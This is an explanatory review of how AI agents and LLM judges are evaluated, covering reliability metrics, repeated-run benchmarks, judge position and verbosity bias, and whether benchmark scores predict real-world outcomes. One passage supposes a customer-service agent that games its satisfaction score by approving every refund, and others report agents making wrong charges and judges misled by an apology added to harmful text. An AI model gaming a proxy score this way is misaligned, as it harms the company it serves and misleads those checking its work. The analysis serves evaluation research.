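| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
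| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rules |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

An agent can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between its successes and failures. If it succeeds at 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which results to check. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination.

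The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is an average of the scores for outcomes, actions and resources, and predictability is the Brier score alone.

Safety has a separate score:

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity)

The researchers keep safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. If an agent causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks, its safety score falls only from 1 to 0.99, which would lower an average of four dimensions by 0.0025. They recommend a separate, hard constraint against any fall in safety.

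The ICML version also corrects the formula for outcome consistency. As Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains, the earlier formula gave a negative result for any task with both successes and failures, and the software raised that result to zero. An agent that solved a task four times out of five therefore got the same score as one that solved it three times out of five. The new formula gives them 0.36 and 0.04 respectively. It describes only the runs that took place, so it still has the upward bias shown in the example of the erratic agent.

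### What the 15 models showed

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The dimensions changed at different rates. Recent models were much better calibrated and broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violations there were wrong charges and refunds. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

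Most agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. On the tracker, accuracy with reworded instructions ranged from 76% to 96% of its normal level, depending on the agent. The effect was larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. The researchers suggest that τ-bench allows only a few valid sequences of actions, which limits the effect of a misreading, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question may begin a different web search.

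Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. Another reason is that the formula counts repeated failure as consistency, so a high score for a weak agent may only mean that it nearly always fails. The least accurate agent on the tracker solved 16.7% of tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.80, while another solved 71.1% and scored 0.71.

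The main finding, that reliability lags behind accuracy, depends partly on how reliability is scored. Some robustness scores were already close to 1 and had little room to rise. The Brier score tends to rise with accuracy. An agent that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% scores 0.91, though neither agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. More accurate agents did score as more reliable, with a correlation of about 0.92 across the tracker's 15 agents, but a difference of about 40 points in accuracy corresponded to a difference of only 0.1 in overall reliability.

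The separate metrics are more informative than the overall score, but even they have wide margins of error on τ-bench, which had only 26 tasks. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could and acknowledge that agents may be less consistent at the settings people normally use.

### Humanity's First Exam

A simpler test is to ask easy questions repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. The correct answer may differ between variants.

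Each model answered every question six times. The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the chance that all 16 answers, four to each of the four questions, are correct.

| Model | One answer | Four answers to one question | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
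| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The best five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Some drop is inevitable because that measure fails a whole family if one of its 16 answers is wrong.

The drop comes partly from questions that a model always gets wrong and partly from variation between runs on questions that it sometimes gets right. For the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, almost none of the drop comes from variation between runs. Its chance of at least one correct answer in four was 97.9%, and its chance of four correct answers was 97.5%, so it failed the same 2% or so of questions nearly every time. Those questions caused it to fail 7.6% of the families. Across all 18 models, each cause accounted for about half of the shortfall.

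Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because nearly every model solved nearly every family at least once. But a single correct answer in 16 counts as solving a family, so a model that can never answer one of the four variants still gets full credit for ability. The errors in one family about spatial reasoning look more like a shared weakness than inconsistency. In that family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three variants combined.

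About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort lowered its family pass^4 from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks.

The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier group had got it wrong, so these percentages don't estimate how often models fail at everyday questions. However, 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after they had finished collecting questions. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but the researchers didn't ask them to repeat the questions or try the variants, so the study can't show that people are more consistent than the models.

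### Repeated runs of agents in late 2026

Agents given longer jobs vary far more. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran models eight times on financial auditing tasks:

| Model | One attempt | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

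Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest average score of the four models but ranked second when every attempt had to succeed. It solved fewer tasks on average than GPT-6 Astra but was more consistent across attempts.

GPT-6 Astra was among the steadier models on a different test, in which *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each task in a set of business workflows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra had nearly the same average, 59.2% and 58.3%, but their estimated chances of succeeding all 20 times were 25.4% and 46.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is thus a real example of the erratic agent, and GPT-6 Astra of the steady one. Consistency evidently depends on the kind of work as well as the model, so a result from one benchmark may not apply to another.

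Programming shows a similar gap. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models five times each on 100 software tasks written by experienced engineers. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks in all five runs. The team chose difficult tasks, so the figure would be lower for routine work.

The average success rate is often good enough for ranking models. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming in a game engine, success was about 31 points lower when models had to succeed in all five attempts rather than at least one, yet rankings by a single attempt and by five successes correlated at 0.90. Someone deciding whether an agent can work unattended needs the stricter success rate as well as the ranking.

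### Whether better models make reliability redundant

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and a high enough average success rate also guarantees high consistency. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time must have a true outcome consistency of at least 0.96, whereas one that succeeds 80% of the time can have any value from 0.36 to 1.

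Some evidence supports this view. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long sequences of dependent software calls, leading models lost only 1.8 to 3.8 points when all five attempts had to succeed instead of one, while the small model GPT-5.4 mini lost 26.3. GPT-6.2 Astra's nearly identical results from run to run on *Humanity's First Exam* also fit this view.

The accuracy an agent needs depends on how often people use it. If an agent handles 100 requests a day with 99% accuracy, and its failures are independent, only about 37% of days will pass without a failure. At 99.9% accuracy, about 90% will. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, an essay on an early version of the Princeton study, estimate that reliability will stop being a separate concern in high-stakes autonomous work only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to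 reach that level, but acknowledge that they could be wrong.

Below that level, the pattern of failures matters to users, who can route a kind of task to a person if the agent always fails at it, but have to check everything if its failures are unpredictable. Developers also tend to give more capable agents harder work, as the auditing and programming tests do, and on that work the gap between occasional and consistent success is still large. The objection is right about tasks that models have nearly mastered, but they have not yet reached that level on much of the work people want agents to do.

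### When variation is useful

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be of little use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* accepts this and suggests that users leave out or reweight metrics that conflict with their aims. An agent that tries different routes to a solution may also cope better with an unexpected obstacle, even though it scores worse on action consistency.

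Variation is also harmless, and often helpful, when the results are easy to check. If a program can verify each attempt at a mathematical proof, a mathematician can let a model try a hundred times and keep an attempt that works. Pass@k is the relevant measure in this case, but it would be wrong for an agent that issues refunds, because a later correct attempt does not undo an earlier wrong payment.

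For some uses, a model's answers should vary as much as people's do. Companies and researchers sometimes use language models to simulate survey respondents, and *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares such models with real people. When a question was reworded, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time. One model, Scout, did so about 90% of the time. The other eight always gave the same answer, which made them more consistent than Scout but worse at imitating people.

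### Consistent pursuit of the wrong aim

None of the consistency measures shows whether an agent is trying to do the right thing. Scout's individual answers were stable but did not describe a coherent personality. It gave the same answer about 93% of the time when asked a question again, but about 21% of the time it gave contradictory answers to personality questions with opposite meanings.

*Humanity's First Exam* reports that in 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given, or accepted a false premise. A model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong every time if it always gives the textbook answer to a riddle whose key detail has changed.

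An agent may also succeed by the test's standard while pursuing an aim that its users don't share. Suppose a company builds a customer service agent and scores each conversation by whether the customer leaves satisfied. The agent learns to approve every refund, which loses the company money. It does this in every run, however the customer words the request and even when a tool fails, and it correctly predicts that customers will be satisfied. Its consistency, robustness and calibration are therefore excellent, even though it isn't doing what the company wants.

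The compliance metric could detect this if the company had written down its refund policy and checked conversations against it. The other metrics could not, because they measure success as the test defines it.

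## Experiments on language models used as judges

LLM judges can be just as consistently wrong as agents, and their faults affect the growing share of published tests that rely on them.

### How an LLM judge works

To score an answer, the tester's software sends the judge a prompt containing the original question, one or more answers and grading instructions. The judge writes an assessment and ends with a verdict in a fixed format, such as a letter or a number. A small program called a parser then extracts the verdict.

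*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main ways to use a language model as a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score, for example from 1 to 10. The tester can also give the judge a correct answer for reference.

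MT-Bench consists of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. The same study also found three weaknesses:

- Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. When the researchers swapped two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%.
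- Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. The researchers padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list that each already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.
- An answer can mislead the judge. GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, including an elementary problem that it could solve when asked directly. With a reference answer in the prompt, it accepted 3 of 20.

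### Consistent judges with position bias

A judge that always picked the first answer, regardless of content, would give the same verdicts every time, so its test-retest reliability would be perfect. But if the better answer came first in half the pairs, the judge would be right half the time, no better than chance. If one system's answers always came first, that system would win every comparison. Repeating the test would not reveal this bias, but swapping the order of the answers would, because every verdict would then switch to the other system.

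Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, looked for this pattern in real judges. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench. They compared the judges' verdicts with the benchmarks' labels, had judges repeat the same comparisons three to five times, and presented each pair in both orders.

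Their measure of position bias is the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer in the first position. It runs from 0 to 0.5, and the imaginary judge would score 0.5. These are some of the results on MT-Bench:

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Position bias | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |
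| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% |

Of the 16 judges in the main analysis (the appendix lists 17), only Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had both reliability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. A bias of 0.192 means one position won about 69% of the time. Differences in answer quality can't explain this, because every answer appeared in both positions.

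Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were both consistent and nearly unbiased, so high reliability doesn't itself produce bias. A judge with low overall bias can still give unstable verdicts. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020, yet 18.1% of its verdicts changed with the order. Changes in opposite directions cancel in the overall figure, and some may be random. A tester therefore needs to report both the overall bias and the share of verdicts that change.

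The researchers set the temperature to zero and switched off or restricted the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. Judges that reason at length may behave differently.

Position bias can be large enough to create an apparent improvement. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answers came first, which is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons of win rates. The advantage varied between systems, reaching 25 points for one, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results balances the advantage, but only about 16% of the papers Anand audited reported controlling the order.

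Anand also found that caching can make test-retest reliability look perfect. The service that passed requests to the judges saved their replies, and at first it returned a stored copy for 99.8% of the repeats, so those repeats matched the earlier replies without the judges having judged again.

### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement with human labels can also make a poor judge look good. Suppose a person prefers the first answer in 80 of 100 pairs and the second in 20. The judge that always picks the first answer agrees with this person 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement:

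kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept its overall proportions of verdicts but assigned them at random. Here it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.8)/0.2 = 0.

Suppose a second judge picks the first answer in 70 pairs and agrees with the person on 86. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.63. The second judge's raw agreement is only six points higher, but its kappa shows that it is far more informative.

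In the study by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of any judge on MT-Bench, at 0.511, and a raw agreement of 0.849. They attribute the 34-point gap to chance agreement, but the two figures cover different sets of pairs, because their raw agreement leaves out pairs that the human called a tie and kappa includes them.

If chance agreement is about one-third, the reported figure for three possible verdicts, a kappa of 0.511 implies that the judge agreed with the labels on 1/3 + 0.511 × 2/3, or 67.4%, of all pairs. Including ties therefore accounts for an estimated 17.5 points of the gap (0.849 to 0.674), and correcting for chance accounts for the other 16.3 (0.674 to 0.511). If chance agreement were 40% instead, the split would be about 14 and 20 points, so the treatment of ties would still account for a substantial part of the gap.

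With a kappa of 0.511, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In the original MT-Bench study, two humans agreed on 63% of first-round comparisons when ties counted, which gives a kappa of about 0.45, assuming the same level of chance agreement. But the two studies may have handled ties differently.

Benchmarks with objectively correct answers separate good judges from bad ones better than benchmarks of preferences do. Judges' kappa ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, which records preferences, but from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, which records which answer is correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so a judge can evidently match people's preferences while being poor at spotting errors. This 15-place drop is the largest in the study's table, though the abstract gives the maximum as 14.

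### Internal consistency and the set of answers

Some testers try to avoid human labels by calculating the internal consistency of a judge's scores. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 judged answers against checklists in Zhu's experiment, its scores had almost the same internal consistency as error-free labels.

The coefficient depends on how verdicts vary between answers and between lines of the checklist. With one judge and one prompt, the data don't show how verdicts would vary with a different scorer, so the judge's influence can't be separated from the rest. In one of Zhu's simulations, a judge that got 10% of verdicts wrong had a coefficient of 0.451, while another that got 20% wrong had a coefficient of 0.457 because the answers it scored varied more in quality.

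The dependability index, a related statistic, can also be mistaken for a measure of accuracy. When an answer had to make at least five of the ten points on its checklist to pass, the judge's decisions were right 92.8% of the time, but the index was only 0.60. The index was even lower for the error-free labels, at 0.54.

Comparing the judge with correct labels was much more informative. The judge wrongly credited answers with 10.4% of the points they had left out, but rejected only 0.1% of the points they had made. For example, it credited an explanation of refrigerators with mentioning an expansion valve, although the text mentions no valve. A pass mark based on this judge would therefore let through too many answers. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of the 85 errors, so the tester would also know which lines to rewrite.

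These figures cover only the 180 answers whose verdicts the parser could read. It could not parse the verdicts for another 30, and counting those as wrong decisions would lower accuracy at the five-point pass mark from 92.8% to 79.5%.

### Replacing the judge

When a tester switches judges, a system's score may change even though its answers haven't. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared two kinds of judge upgrade: moving to larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and moving through successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax.

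On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to be hard for judges, the smallest Qwen3 model was 46.3% accurate and the next size up was 61.7% accurate. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a statistically significant difference. The best judge depended on the dataset.

Two judges can be equally accurate and still disagree. If each is right on 80% of pairs but they make different mistakes, they could disagree on as many as 40%. Leaderboard maintainers who change the judge should therefore rescore the old answers.

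More accurate judges tended to have less position bias, but they still had some. On LLMBar, swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 model and 14.7% of those from MiniMax-M2.7.

### Whether judges still prefer long answers

The evidence on verbosity bias is mixed, partly because researchers measure it differently. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they concluded that verbosity bias has become much smaller since 2023.

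Yang and colleagues added the same harmless padding to answers. Their measure of bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Anand had judges score each answer on its own, from 0 to 5, and found correlations of 0.21 to 0.25 between length and score on questions from three public benchmarks.

A correlation between length and score can't show whether judges reward length itself, because a longer answer may be more complete. Padding is a better test because it adds length without adding useful content. The results suggest that newer judges resist padding much better than the weakest ones, but that testers still need to check for it. Anand found almost no correlation on questions that set limits on format and length, so wording questions carefully may help.

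### Panels of judges and more questions

Another way to improve the scores is to let several judges vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 89.6% of the time. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the formula that Yang and colleagues use gives only 80.5%.

The measured correlations were about that high or higher. Across repeated samples from the same model, errors on LLMBar had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3. Panels that combined different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

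Debate between judges appeared to help more. When the smallest Qwen3 model was paired with a much stronger judge, accuracy rose by about 30 points between the first round and the final verdict. However, the software counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and kept no record of when this happened, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the debate.

Adding questions reduces some kinds of error, but not a judge's tendency to favour particular systems, which affects every question. With one judge and unlimited questions, the highest possible reliability is

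variance between systems ÷ (variance between systems + variance from the judge's preferences for particular systems)

If these variances are 4 and 1, reliability can't exceed 0.8 however many questions the tester adds. For 0-to-5 scores on MT-Bench questions, Anand estimated the limit at 0.798 with six current judges. The limit rose to 0.986 when judges instead chose the better of two answers, shown in both orders, though that experiment used only 11 systems. Pairwise comparison therefore seems to make judges agree more about which systems are better, as long as the tester balances the order of the answers.

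### Assumptions behind the use of judges

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted LLM judges before testing four assumptions: that judges can stand in for people, that they are capable evaluators, that their use can safely expand, and that they save money.

The first assumption usually rests on a correlation with human ratings, but the people and the judge may have rated different things. In SummEval, a widely used collection of human ratings of summaries, raters compared five summaries at a time and scored the fluency of each from 1 to 5. Later studies asked LLM judges to score one summary at a time, or used scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. Some also changed or omitted the definition of fluency.

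A judge's explanation may sound convincing without describing how the judge reached its verdict. Judges that screen for harmful text can also respond to superficial features. In one experiment, adding an apology to a harmful answer could make a judge classify it as harmless.

Wider use of model judges creates another problem when developers also use related models to generate training data. Judges tend to favour output from their own family of models, so a new model may score well because it has learned the judge's style. The savings from using model judges may also look smaller once the effects on paid human raters and the energy use of large models are included.

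This is a position paper based on a selective reading of the literature, so it can't show how common the problems are. But a team can test the first three assumptions for its own judge.

### When human raters disagree

A judge that disagrees with a human rater is not necessarily wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item can have several correct ratings, depending on how the rater interprets the instructions. This can happen with questions about toxicity, helpfulness and even factual accuracy. Random error in human ratings also weakens their correlation with any judge's scores, as the attenuation formula shows.

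The case for LLM judges is strongest here, because human raters can be noisier than LLM judges. Anand used SummEval to measure how much individual raters favoured particular systems, relative to the real differences between the systems. The figure was 0.07 to 0.13 for LLM judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for paid online workers. Two LLM judges were about as reliable as three experts.

Greater reliability brought only a modest gain in agreement with the experts. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, while agreement with the experts' ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.596 to 0.710. The judges also remained poor at identifying the experts' three favourite systems, finding 23% to 32% of them, compared with the 19% expected by chance.

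Judges can also appear to outperform people because of how researchers compare them. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of how well 400 notes by programmers explained the reason for a change to software. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle several raters and ordered scores. GPT-4's agreement with the median of six human ratings was 0.75, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.69.

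That comparison favours GPT-4, because a median is less noisy than one person's rating. When the researchers compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.78, slightly above GPT-4's.

Looking only at disputed items also distorts the comparison between a judge and human raters. The raters disagree on these items by definition, so a judge that played no part in selecting them will tend to look better. On disputed summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo seemed to agree with the human consensus much better than people did, but a person put in the judge's place appeared to have a similar lead.

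Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, fell significantly below the fairer human baseline in all nine overall comparisons. These comparisons all concerned software, so judges may do better or worse on other work. A judge that performs worse than a human expert may still be useful if the alternative is a few inconsistent ratings from people with less expertise.

Some human disagreement is worth preserving. If people from different groups disagree about whether a remark is hateful, a judge that always gives the same verdict is more consistent than they are, but the tester loses information about who objects and why.

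### What a sound validation includes

Norman and colleagues propose a minimum set of checks for any judge. Together with the other studies, it suggests the following:

- Define the criterion, and give the human raters and the judge the same instructions and scale.
- Where correct answers exist, compare the judge with them and report wrongful acceptances and rejections separately.
- Where opinions legitimately differ, collect several human ratings and compare the judge with a person whose rating is left out of the consensus.
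- Report raw agreement and kappa for the same items, with the same treatment of ties.
- Present every pair in both orders, and report both the overall bias and the share of verdicts that change.
- Repeat the judgments at least three times, and make sure that each reply is new.
- Add padding to some answers to see whether the verdict changes.
- Use at least two datasets, including one with objectively correct answers. Material like that which the judge will score in practice is the most relevant.
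- Keep the judge's version, prompt and raw replies, count the verdicts that the parser couldn't read, and repeat the checks when the judge changes.

The separate error rates are especially important when a score decides whether a system is safe enough to use. Suppose the health service in the triage example used an LLM judge to find missed emergencies, and the judge overlooked one in ten of them but raised no false alarms. A chatbot that missed 2.2% of emergencies would appear to miss 1.98%, just under the service's 2% limit.

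## Comparisons of test scores with behaviour in particular applications

Even if the judge graded every response correctly, the score would measure only how often the health service's chatbot misses emergencies in the test. Finding out whether the score predicts what happens when the public uses the chatbot requires measuring its behaviour outside the test.

### Why each use needs its own evidence

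Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions in a medical licensing exam correctly. A hospital doctor might use it to get a long list of rare diagnoses worth considering, while a member of the public might need one clear instruction on whether to call an ambulance for a headache. The doctor types in examination findings and test results, but the member of the public may forget to mention a stiff neck. A bad suggestion wastes a minute of the doctor's time but could lead to the other person's death. Evidence that the exam score predicts good results for doctors is therefore weak evidence that it predicts good results for the public.

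A model's score may depend on how the model is accessed. Testers usually send prompts through an API, which lets software query a model directly, but most people use a chat website or app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems by both routes. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API on average, and the two rankings of the seven systems had an average correlation of 0.52. The rankings agreed least where the systems had similar scores. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where scores ran from about 92% to 96%, and 0.96 on a knowledge test where they ran from 12% to 63%.

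Chat websites add hidden instructions to what the user types. When the researchers added approximate copies of these instructions to their API prompts, the answers became about as inconsistent between runs as those from the websites, but the accuracy gap remained. The researchers couldn't confirm that the websites and the API used the same version of each model, so part of the gap may come from differences between versions, but either way the published score is a poor guide for someone choosing a chatbot.

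### Setting a score against an outside outcome

To test predictive validity, researchers choose an outcome that matters in the application, such as whether patients get the right diagnosis. They measure it separately from the test and check how well the test scores predict it. Psychologists call this outcome a criterion. In the strict sense, predictive validity means that the scores predict a criterion measured later, while concurrent validity applies when both are measured at about the same time. The timing matters less for a fixed version of a model than for a person, because the model doesn't learn or age between measurements.

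A test score that predicts which model will do best in use may not predict how often that model will fail or which cases it will get wrong. Rankings that carry over between benchmarks can have the same limitation.

### Psychological questionnaires given to models

Some researchers measure a model's attitudes with questionnaires written for people, for instance by asking how far it agrees that "Women are too easily offended". Psychologists have validated many of these questionnaires on humans. People who score high on the best-known sexism scale tend to judge female job applicants more harshly. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, examined whether three such questionnaires also work for 17 language models:

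| Concept | Questionnaire | Task outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for women and men of the same age and occupation |
| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to a US city |
| Morality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Advise people on 227 moral dilemmas |

Reliability was measured as the share of answers that stayed the same when the prompt was altered. After rewording, most models were about as consistent as the 144 people who answered both versions. Replacing a colon with a question mark usually left at least 75% of answers unchanged. Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers about sexism, close to the rate expected from choosing at random among six options. Gemma 3 1B changed its answer to every item about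 racism, although it had changed none when only the punctuation differed.

The questionnaires showed some convergent validity. Models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. But with only 17 models, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.8.

The questionnaire scores did not predict behaviour. For morality, the correlations with the advice task were negative or weakly positive. For sexism and racism they were negative, so the models that looked least prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to do worst on the task. In the housing task, the researchers rated neighbourhoods on income, unemployment and similar measures, then compared the average ratings of the neighbourhoods the models suggested to white and Black users. The gap in favour of white users rose from 0.86 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to 3.21 for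 the 72-billion version, even though larger models tended to score lower for racism on the questionnaire.

Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about sensitive subjects trigger safeguards that subtler tasks do not. Small models may treat the two groups alike because they don't know which neighbourhoods are richer, which could explain why the smallest Gemma model had a gap of only 0.01. Even so, a developer who picked a model for its low questionnaire score could end up with one that steers Black users towards poorer areas.

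The sexism result is less secure because of how the researchers scored the letters. They counted words from five lists and calculated how much more often stereotypically female words appeared in women's letters, and stereotypically male words in men's, where a score of 1 means no stereotyping. However, the published list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but omits "his".

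Suppose a model writes the same 300-word letter for Kelly and Joseph, changing only the name and pronouns. Kelly's letter contains "her" ten times, Joseph's contains "his" eight times and "him" twice, and each has five other communal words. The odds of a communal word are 2.2 times as high in Kelly's letter, and the average odds ratio over the five word lists is 1.24. The models in the study scored between 1.42 and 1.75, so pronouns could account for a good part of the apparent sexism. The study also used only one task for each concept, and a different task might have given a different result.

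### Ratings of teaching and what pupils learned

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, used an outcome much further from the test, namely how much children learned. They asked 16 language models to read transcripts of mathematics lessons from American primary schools and rate seven aspects of the teaching, such as how the teacher dealt with mistakes. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video. Each teacher also had a value-added score, which estimates how much more the teacher's pupils improved on tests over the year than their earlier results and background would predict.

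The researchers checked whether each model ranked pairs of lessons in the same order as the experts did, and whether its order matched the value-added scores. The models agreed with each other more than with the experts. Models that agreed more with the experts were not correspondingly better at identifying the classes that learned more, and many models tended to give higher ratings to lessons from classes that learned less.

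Hardy and Kim combined the ratings of several models, giving more weight to those that had done well on benchmarks of teaching knowledge. This often made the ratings match learning less closely, as did keeping only the ratings on which three models agreed. Like panels of LLM judges, the models shared errors that voting could not remove.

To find where the errors came from, the researchers took the squared difference between each rating and the value-added score, after putting both on a common scale, and divided its variation among the possible sources. These are the main ones:

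| Source of variation in the error | Estimated share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 7% | 2–18% |
| Prompt | 2% | 0–58% |
| Item (aspect of teaching rated) | 8% | 1–62% |
| Lesson | 2% | 0–3% |
| Combination of model, item and lesson | 19% | 5–23% |
| Combination of model, prompt and lesson | 14% | 4–17% |
| Combination of all four, plus noise | 24% | 6–29% |

Hardy and Kim conclude that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounts for only 15% of the error, so switching either is unlikely to fix the problem. The evidence for this is stronger for models than for prompts, because the interval for prompts reaches 58%. The combinations in the table mean that a model could have a large error on one lesson and a small one on another without being better or worse overall.

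They also attribute much of the error to training the models share. This table gives that claim limited support, since the sources that don't involve the model add up to only about 19%. A second analysis, which tracked whether each rating was too high or too low, fits the claim better, because the models often erred in the same direction on the same aspect of the same lesson.

Value-added scores are noisy, and they describe a teacher's whole year, whereas the models were given part of one lesson. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.3 and the value-added scores 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.19. But random noise would not make a positive relationship consistently negative. Value-added scores also leave out what the pupils' tests don't measure, such as whether the children came to enjoy mathematics.

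### Medical exams and patient records

Medicine offers a more direct comparison, because hospitals record what doctors decided about real patients. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, used such records to check MedQA, a benchmark of questions from the US medical licensing exam. They matched each question to ten patients at a large academic hospital whose doctors' plans mentioned the drug or diagnosis that was the right answer. These are the results for four of the seven models in their table, with a last column calculated from the other three:

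| Model | MedQA | Patient cases | Cases matched to questions it got right | Cases matched to questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

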